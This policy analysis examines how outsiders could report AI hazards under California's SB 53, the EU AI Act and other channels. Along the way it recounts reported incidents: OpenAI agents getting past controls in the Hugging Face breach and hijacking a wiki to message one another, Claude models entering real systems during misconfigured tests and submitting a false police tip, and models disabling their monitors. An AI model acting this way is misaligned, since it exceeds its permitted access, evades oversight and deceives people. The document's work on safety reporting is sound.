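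Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

The definition helps explain why the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. Nobody was injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The item on deception is arguably a closer call, because OpenAI's agents got past its controls during a test of hacking, not one designed to bring out deception. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Newsom should have chosen the stricter bill.

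SB 53 provides for a yearly review of some of its definitions, for which the California Department of Technology has been taking public comments. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as an incident.

### What happens to a report

A developer must report an incident involving one of its frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

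Developers and members of the public can now file reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. By law, Cal OES must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, but it does not have to reply to either. By contrast, SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates to safety staff who raise a serious danger internally.

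Cal OES does not say how many reports it has received. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the governor, with combined figures and no names. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so unreviewed reports from the public might not be counted.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, possibly with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it keeps dangerous details from attackers. But the permitted recipients do not include other developers or the businesses that use their models, so a California deployer could be using a model with a weakness described in a report and not be told. NASA, by comparison, publishes pilots' reports after removing the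 names.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published advice on implementing it in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Congress could still override the law. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule as a substitute, even if that rule does not require reports to be sent to California. The state might then learn of an incident only from the federal government, the public or the news.

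### Three outsiders who might use the portal

SB 53 would do little for some of the people who could fill in the form. Examples include an engineer at a cloud provider who notices a customer's AI agents scanning strangers' computers for weaknesses, an evaluator who finds before a model's release that it can disable the software meant to monitor it, and a user who ends up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice about medication.

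| Outsider | Is it a critical safety incident? | Must the outsider report it? | Does SB 53 protect the outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Probably not, without grave harm or deception of the developer | No, unless the model is its own | No, with a possible exception for safety staff at a cloud company that also develops frontier models |
| Evaluator | Possibly, if the model used deception that the test was not designed to bring out | No | Probably not |
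| Harmed user | Probably not | No | No |

**The cloud provider** has seen an attempted attack, which is not enough for the incident to qualify. The form must include the reasons the incident qualifies, but the provider may not know which model is running on its machines, let alone how much computing power was used to train it. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also train frontier models, but their duty to report covers only their own models. If Google noticed another developer's model attacking someone from a Google data centre, SB 53 would not require it to tell the state.

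The engineer also has weak legal protection. SB 53's employee protections bind frontier developers and cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but mainly for reporting violations of law, and a customer's dangerous experiment may not be illegal.

The evaluator has the best chance of finding something reportable. Deception doesn't count if the test was designed to see whether the model would deceive its developer, but it might if the model hid its actions during an unrelated test, such as one of its coding ability. Telling the developer about such an incident could start the 15-day reporting period, because the developer would then have discovered it. The evaluator cannot easily check whether the developer filed a report, since the reports are confidential.

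An evaluator's contract may also forbid it to talk to the state. SB 53 stops developers from silencing "covered employees" by contract, but the definition does not specify whose employees they are, so a lawyer could argue that an evaluator's risk assessors qualify. According to the California Assembly analysis, however, late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which counts against this reading.

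Under SB 53, one user's injury counts only if it came from loss of control of the model or from someone tampering with its weights. The law does not define loss of control, and a chatbot that gives bad advice in an ordinary conversation does not obviously fit. An autonomous agent that ignored instructions to stop and injured the same person would be a much stronger case. Someone harmed by a medicine can report it through MedWatch without meeting any such test, and the FDA can look for similar reports. If Cal OES accepts only cases that qualify individually, it may never see a pattern of similar injuries.

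### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. A *serious incident* is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

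*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition requires harm, so it would leave out many close calls. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice have more specific duties. They must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15. The five-day deadline covers theft of model weights, which California's definition leaves out if nobody is hurt.

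The Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay", which is hard for an outsider to check. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to one another. OpenAI later reported this to the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

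Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had only 36 people when the powers took effect. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and turn to its formal powers if the discussions fail, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

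The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, may be the more useful European measure for outsiders. People connected with a developer through their work can send encrypted, anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the Act and exchange messages with the office while staying anonymous. Unlike NASA, the office can therefore ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions and tell them what happened with their report.

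EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and suppliers' staff, so the evaluator and the cloud engineer might both qualify. The harmed user probably would not, because they did not learn of the problem through work. An American evaluator working for an American developer would probably find this protection hard to use. A hazard that breaks no rule might not count, because the law covers only legal breaches.

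The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, to tell the system's provider and the national authorities if they identify a serious incident. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. The EU duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

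### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may be better placed than Cal OES to question a company's account, because its department already supervises banks and insurers. As in California, only developers must report. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's.

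The federal government has no equivalent. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, could help with a bug in a program used to train models. It was not set up to take reports from a user harmed by a chatbot or an evaluator who has seen a model evade its monitor. The voluntary programme proposed in Congress in June would come closer to an equivalent.

### Whether a regulator is a good recipient

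The main argument for reporting to a regulator is that developers hold most of the evidence. Singer and colleagues support letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims. An outsider who reports a flaw to CERT/CC may get only a denial from the developer, whereas the AI Office can demand the documents that the denial is based on.

California's SB 53 tells Cal OES to review developers' reports and lets it pass them on, but does not authorise it to demand an answer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For someone deciding where to send a report, Cal OES therefore has an obvious drawback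 of a regulator, its closeness to a prosecutor, but lacks a regulator's main advantage, the power to demand an answer.

That closeness matters because SB 53 does not stop the state from using a report against the company that files it. The FAA had to accept a ban on using pilots' reports against them after its programme failed in 1975. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that inadequate safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach when no Californian rule required it to, so another company's lawyers might well conclude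 from the lawsuit that the company should say as little as possible.

The lawsuit is weaker evidence against reporting to regulators than it first appears. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying hidden. Bonta is suing over OpenAI's security and its public statements, and a company that concealed a breach might face a worse case. OpenAI had also asked California in August, before the lawsuit, to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to reach models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover some hazards, though only those involving computer security. OpenAI may feel differently now that it has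 been sued.

Fear of prosecution mainly affects developers, while cloud providers and evaluators have more reason to fear losing developers' business. A government could protect cloud providers and evaluators by law, which a university or a volunteer website cannot do. California protects certain employees but leaves most outsiders to rely on whatever their contracts allow.

The argument for a narrow definition is that a government office can read only a limited number of reports. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Scoop*, an Axios story (Mills, 2026). If a unit of 36 people received 20,000 of these, and each person assessed one every working day, the unit would need more than two years to finish. Most of the incidents may be trivial, but somebody has to look at them to find out. A high threshold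 avoids this work by assuming that the developer will recognise the serious cases, but hazards usually look minor before they hurt anyone, as the close calls over the Potomac did.

California is considering a wider definition. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The governor's office published their recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw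 Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A wider definition would help evaluators most, because more of what they find would be reportable. Independent testing would also let more evaluators notice hazards early. But unless the new law lets them report directly to the state without breaking their contracts, they would still depend on the developer to pass on their warnings.

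## Design features for reports of AI hazards from outside the developer

Six of the channels described so far accept reports from people outside the company responsible for the problem, but they offer those people very different things.

| | ASRS | MedWatch | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | California's portal | EU whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | NASA | FDA | Carnegie Mellon University | Mostly university researchers | Cal OES | EU AI Office |
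| Funder | FAA | FDA's own budget | US government, through CISA | Unclear | State of California | European Union |
| Who may report | People who work in aviation | Anyone; manufacturers must | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone; frontier developers must | People connected with a developer through work |
| What the reporter gains | Possible waiver of a fine or suspension | Nothing personal | Help reaching makers, and a public note | One form for many recipients | Nothing personal | Replies while staying anonymous |
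| Protection, and from whom | The FAA may not use the report | Name kept from the manufacturer on request | Name kept from the maker on request | Few personal details; nothing that binds the developer | Confidentiality; some developers' staff also have protection from their employer | Anonymity; protection from retaliation at work |
| Checking of reports | Analysts may phone the reporter but nobody else | Staff evaluate signals | Analysts try to verify | None | Staff must review developers' reports and may review others | The office can investigate |
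| Power to obtain an answer | None | Yes, over manufacturers | None, but it can publish without one | None | None under SB 53 | Can demand documents and impose fines |
| Publication | Reports without names | Reports, and a quarterly list of signals | Usually after 45 days | The reporter decides | Yearly summary from 2027 | Unclear |

The EU tool comes closest to protecting reporters, checking their reports and having the power to act on them, but it covers only suspected breaches of the AI Act. Each of the other channels lacks something that a person who finds a hazard from outside the developer would need, and some of their best features depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

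### What a reporter gets out of it

A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspension. Most outsiders who find an AI hazard have broken no rule that a regulator enforces, so similar protection would give them little reason to report. A researcher probably wants credit and the freedom to publish, which CERT/CC already allows. A deployer wants a working product, and an ordinary user may just want a reply.

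Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries. They call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it suits AI. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined the railway version that NASA runs, and some left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI developers also have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's reporting programmes.

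These are good reasons to doubt a scheme that depends on developers joining, but they matter less for reports from outsiders. CERT/CC doesn't need a software maker's consent to take a report about its product, and a recipient of AI hazard reports wouldn't need a developer's. The railway and hospital versions of ASRS depended on employers signing up. A channel for AI should avoid that condition, because otherwise a cloud provider that wanted to keep a customer happy could shut its engineers out by declining to join.

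Users are harder to reach. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most of their reports will go to the deployer whose app they were using. A new public website would do little to change that. A "report a problem" button in the app would probably collect more reports, provided the deployer had to pass on the serious ones, as drug companies must under MedWatch.

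### Protection from the developer

Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could suspend their licences. Outsiders who find AI hazards usually have more to fear from the developer than from a regulator, because the developer can sue them, close their accounts or hold them to a confidentiality agreement. FAA-style immunity from a regulator's penalties would therefore leave most of them unprotected against the developer.

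People use the term "safe harbour" for two different promises. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from a policy institute, would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, apparently with developers mainly in mind. Both ideas resemble the FAA's waiver. Independent researchers need the other promise, which is the developer's commitment not to sue or ban them for good-faith work.

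Some outsiders resemble pilots because they helped create the hazard. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a test environment was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. An engineer at the partner who noticed the connection might have feared being blamed for it. Limited immunity could help that engineer, but it would not stop Anthropic from choosing another partner.

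The risks differ enough that one kind of protection cannot cover everybody:

| Outsider | Main risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | A lawsuit or a closed account | A safe harbour from the developer, or a law with the same effect |
| Evaluator under contract | Breach of a confidentiality agreement, or loss of the client | A clause in every contract that permits reports to a named recipient |
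| Cloud provider | Breach of a customer's confidence, or loss of the customer | A legal duty to report certain hazards |
| Deployer | Loss of access to the model, or blame for its own part | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
| User | Exposure of private conversations | De-identification |

A duty to report may suit cloud providers better than permission to report. A customer can punish a provider for choosing to report, but has less reason to blame one that was required to, especially if every competitor has the same duty.

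Current protections are patchy. Developers' terms can prohibit some of the methods that researchers use, and Longpre and Appel add that developers' reward programmes for outside finders often cover only security flaws. These programmes may therefore not protect a researcher who tests how a chatbot answers suicidal users. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) mentions punitive account bans as well as lawsuits. A ban may be the more effective deterrent, since a developer can impose one with very little effort or expense and it can end a research project within hours.

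New laws have not given outside researchers the protection they lack. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that ten state bills on frontier AI regulate developers and that none gives AI-assisted security research a safe harbour. One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack assisted by their model as a critical risk. The bill places no duties on researchers, but it gives developers a reason to close accounts that look suspicious, and a researcher testing a system for weaknesses can look much like an attacker. Whistleblower law mainly protects people from retaliation at work, so it does little for a researcher with no working relationship to the developer.

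Evaluators have some leverage over developers because they can publish a flaw without advance notice. Transluce warns in its policy that it may do this if a developer offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Users could suffer, though, if an attacker reads about the flaw before the developer fixes it. Transluce also acknowledges that a binding confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its policy. Evaluators may have to sign such agreements to get access to the most dangerous models, so confidentiality probably restricts reporting most for the models where reports matter most.

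### The March 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, March 2025) sets out the most developed plan for outside reports. Its 34 authors include people from Google, Microsoft, universities and security companies. The paper proposes bringing three practices from software security to AI: legal protection for people who find flaws, standard reports, and developer programmes that receive and coordinate those reports. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to connect everyone involved.

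To provide legal protection, a developer would publish rules for outside testing, such as a ban on touching other users' data, and commit not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. Researchers would also be safe from punitive account bans.

A developer's promise to protect researchers who follow its rules would not cover an attacker who poses as a researcher and steals data, because stealing data breaks the rules. But the developer writes the rules and could make them so narrow that hardly any useful test qualifies. The promise also binds only the developer that makes it, so a researcher who tests a model through a deployer's product would need the deployer's promise too. Neither company can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

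The standard report would record much the same details as FLARE-AI's form. Longpre and Appel also want figures for how often bad outputs occur. Suppose a researcher gets a dangerous answer in 3 of 200 attempts. The observed rate is 1.5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A developer can compare that range with its own tests, which it could not do with a screenshot of one bad answer. The figures do not show how often ordinary users ask such questions, so they measure the model's behaviour under test rather than harm.

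The coordination centre would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including developers, app makers, suppliers of training data and the websites that host models. It would set a period of secrecy, handle requests for more time and eventually inform the public. The main argument for a central body is that flaws often transfer between models.

CERT/CC already does much of this for software and has the contacts, so a second centre could duplicate its work. A better argument for a new body is that many of the flaws Longpre and Appel care about, such as bad mental health advice, can occur without an attacker and fit poorly with CERT/CC's process.

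Longpre and colleagues seem to have taken the risk of duplication seriously. They designed FLARE-AI to connect existing networks instead of replacing them, and they describe closer integration with CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE as an important opportunity. A standard form and some routing therefore exist. Legal protection still depends on each developer, and no one yet does most of the work of a full coordination centre, particularly following a report until someone answers it.

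### Checking a report that depends on the developer's records

An outsider can often check a reported hazard in a public chatbot by repeating the prompt. A hazard in a private test, or in an agent working on another company's systems, is much harder to check because the evidence is in records that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic had trouble finding such hazards even in its own records. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the independent evaluator METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

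Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

No university or volunteer coordinator could have run that search. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing to show its records to an outsider, which suggests that outside access can help even before the outsider reads anything. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have found the gap later anyway.

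A coordinator could check most reports by asking the developer a narrow question instead of obtaining all 481 million transcripts. For example, it could ask whether one of the developer's agents contacted a particular server at 14:05 on 3 June. The developer could search for the address and time and reply without handing over private conversations. Confirmation from the developer would settle who was responsible. Denials would be less reliable, so an independent evaluator with access to the records, ideally one the developer had not hired, could check a sample of them.

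Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none from the incident left to search. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means better ways to tell whose AI agent carried out an action. Attribution would help outsiders more than almost anything else on GovAI's list, because a victim who can tell whose agent was involved knows whom to notify.

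### Getting an answer

The Washington controllers' proposals reached the right agency, but one group never got a formal reply. A developer could also ignore a report of an AI hazard unless someone can insist on an answer or publish the report without one.

CERT/CC's disclosure deadline puts pressure on a maker that could lose customers and can build a fix in time. Transluce has adopted a similar limit for AI. It will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer to disclose a security flaw in a public system, unless both agree to a longer period and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw.

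Transluce sets no such limit for flaws in a model's behaviour, because there may be no known fix. It decides case by case and considers, among other things, whether publication would help consumers choose safer products. This differs from CERT/CC's reason for publishing. Parents who learn that a chatbot handles talk of self-harm badly can stop their child from using it, even if the developer does not know how to fix the model.

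Even when a regulator can demand an answer, vague rules let companies give useless ones. Wei and Heim describe how car makers responded when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and sent confusing replies. One later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied. Wei and Heim also cite research on state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Under these laws, companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

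This is a reason to require AI developers to answer whether a specific event happened, rather than whether they consider it a flaw. "Did your agent submit this form?" is harder to evade than "Was this a safety incident?"

Combining such demands with voluntary reports is risky. Wei and Heim find that systems designed both to learn from mistakes and to punish them are rare, since people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. A neutral recipient could ask the developer first and involve a regulator only if the developer didn't answer. It would have to explain this to reporters in advance, and a deployer worried about its own conduct might still not report.

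### Details that could help an attacker

Removing names does not make every AI hazard report safe to publish. NASA can publish a pilot's account of a confusing chart without helping anyone cause a crash, but a full account of how to get weapons instructions from a model could help someone build a weapon.

The recipient could give different people different amounts of detail. The developer needs the exact prompts. A deployer may only need to know that a model becomes unsafe when it reads uploaded documents, so that it can turn off uploads. The public could get a description of the danger and, later, the remedy. Transluce already plans to sometimes give developers more specific information than it publishes, and to withhold details that would do more harm than good.

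The recipient may also withhold some of its test prompts from the developer, so that it can check a repair with examples the developer has not seen. This makes the developer's work a little harder, and whoever holds the hidden prompts has to keep them safe.

Someone also has to decide who learns of a flaw first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan, published by OpenAI for software flaws found by AI, in which the software's maintainers decide. This makes sense when the maintainers can write the patch. It would be less suitable for a chatbot, because the developer would decide, and its rivals' chatbots may have the same flaw.

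Developers already have a private arrangement for sharing some of this information. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. It covers only risks to national security and public safety, and its use in practice was unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind the agreement, calls for timely notice to the right people in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A neutral recipient could use this network to warn several developers at once, but should not rely on it alone, because outsiders cannot see whether a warning was passed on and the companies have an interest in keeping embarrassing flaws private.

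A more open alternative may be coming. Antipov (2026), in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*, reports that in August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, presented a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry.

Secrecy is least useful for models that anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the flawed copies, so a published prompt would help attackers for as long as they kept the old model.

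After a model's weights are released for download, the recipient of a hazard report can still warn people who run the model for good reasons. A website that hosts the weights could add a notice or stop offering the flawed version, and deployers could switch models or put a filter in front of the old one. These measures would not stop someone who wants to use the flaw. The best time to report a hazard in a downloadable model is therefore before release. Usually only the developer and its evaluators have access then, so the evaluators' freedom to report matters even more for these models.

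### When no single company owns the hazard

NASA sends an alert to whoever has authority over the airport or chart in question. For an AI hazard, several organisations may each control part of the problem.

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, several parties could each fix part of the problem. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The partner could correct the tests. Anthropic could check the connection before each run and change how its models respond when a supposed simulation looks real. The owners of the systems that Claude entered could repair their own security. If one of those owners had reported the intrusion only to the partner, the partner might have fixed the connection without Anthropic learning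 how the model had behaved.

A cloud provider may also be involved. Its staff may see an agent scanning other people's computers, and they can shut down the machine, but only the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do. The developer may be able to explain why it did something else. Each could truthfully respond to a report by saying that part of the problem lies with the others.

FLARE-AI is designed to copy a report to all of them, but this solves only the first part of the problem. Somebody also needs to name one organisation to lead the response and keep a record of what each of the others has agreed to do. CERT/CC does something similar when it lists the status of each maker's product in a public note. The lead should probably be whoever can stop the danger soonest, even if another company caused it. In the example above, that would be the cloud provider until it had stopped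 the scanning, then the deployer or developer.

People reporting an AI hazard should not have to work out who is responsible for handling it. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and sends each to the right agency. That model depends on agencies with known responsibilities. An AI version would have to assign responsibility case by case until contracts or laws settled it, and companies might resist being named as the lead for fear of appearing to admit fault.

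### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders.

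The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. Police officials later met Anthropic representatives, Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

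A shared reporting channel would probably not have exposed the tip any sooner, because nobody outside Anthropic knew there was anything to report. On the police website, the tip looked like any other junk message. Anthropic found most such cases by reviewing transcripts. It began this review in July with cybersecurity tests and looked for less serious problems only later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). It is unclear how many of the 81 days had passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A deadline for telling those affected could have shortened only the time after that.

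Agent attribution might have helped more. If Claude's submission had carried a mark identifying it as Anthropic's, the website could have rejected it automatically and notified the company the same day.

If a State Department official had recognised the visa applications filed in May as the work of an AI agent and reported them, Anthropic could have learned, roughly two months before the Philadelphia tip, that its models were filling in real forms. This was unlikely, since the department may have had no reason to suspect an AI agent. Some outsiders do reach the developer unaided. Rijo notes that the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service that appears in Anthropic's report, contacted the company.

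The channel would have been most useful once Anthropic had found the tip. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The paper omits the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gives less detail than it otherwise would have. A neutral recipient could have sent a warning without names to other developers, whose models might be doing similar exercises on live websites. It could also have told other police forces and emergency services to check their rejected messages for invented tips.

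A recipient could also have asked for missing facts. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report does not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts the company reviewed. Nobody outside the company has verified the cases. Without access to Anthropic's records, though, the recipient would have had to take the answers on trust.

No reporting channel could have corrected the model. Anthropic is changing Claude's training and has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. These changes are substantial given that the tip did no apparent harm, and Anthropic made them without a neutral recipient. The case therefore supports warning others more than it supports putting pressure on Anthropic.

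Public online reporting forms are vulnerable to false reports from AI models. Claude invented a report and submitted it through such a form, without anyone asking it to deceive the police. A person who wanted to flood a channel for AI hazards could have a model write thousands of reports more convincing than that one.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that a shared channel receives 10,000 reports a month, slightly more than ASRS does. Two people screen each one, as at NASA, and each spends 10 minutes on it. The screening takes

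10,000 × 2 × 10 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours.

If each analyst has 130 hours a month for this work after meetings, training and leave, the channel needs about 26 analysts. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how many people would use such a channel.

Software could close obvious spam and duplicates before anyone reads them. The table below assumes that it closes 70% of reports.

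| How the channel screens reports | Hours a month | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read every report | 3,333 | 26 |
| Software closes 70%, and two people read each of the rest | 1,000 | 8 |
| The same, but one person also reads half of the closed reports | 1,583 | 12 |
| Someone sends 40,000 extra reports, and two people read them all | 16,667 | 128 |

The saving is large, but the software will make mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 monthly reports describe a serious hazard and the software wrongly closes 5% of those. The channel then loses five serious reports a month, or 60 a year. If half of the closed reports are each read by one person, the channel should recover about 30 of the 60, but it would need four or five more analysts. A spot check of 5% of the closed reports would take less than half an analyst's time and show roughly how often the software is wrong, but it would recover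 only about three serious reports a year.

The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Software trained on past reports will probably do worst with a hazard unlike any of them, which may be the kind the channel most needs to catch. If it favours reports of actual harm, it will discard near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Even duplicates can be valuable. In a study of aircraft striking wildlife, also cited by Wei and Heim, 7% of reports had already come from another source when air traffic staff added information to them. Software should therefore group similar reports and keep them all, so that an analyst can see, for example, that 40 people have described the same behaviour.

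Screening also takes less analyst time than investigation. If one report in 20 needs a full eight-hour day of investigation, that adds 4,000 hours of work a month, which would require 31 more analysts. Automated sorting would reduce this work only if it closed reports that needed investigation.

It is hard to stop a flood of false reports without hindering real reporters. The channel could limit how many reports each person sends, but it would then have to know who sent them. It could ask for a session number that the developer can match to its logs, but a bystander whose website an agent has attacked will not have one. It could take names in confidence and remove them later, as NASA does. That would deter some people who want complete anonymity, so the channel might accept anonymous reports but look for independent evidence before acting on them.
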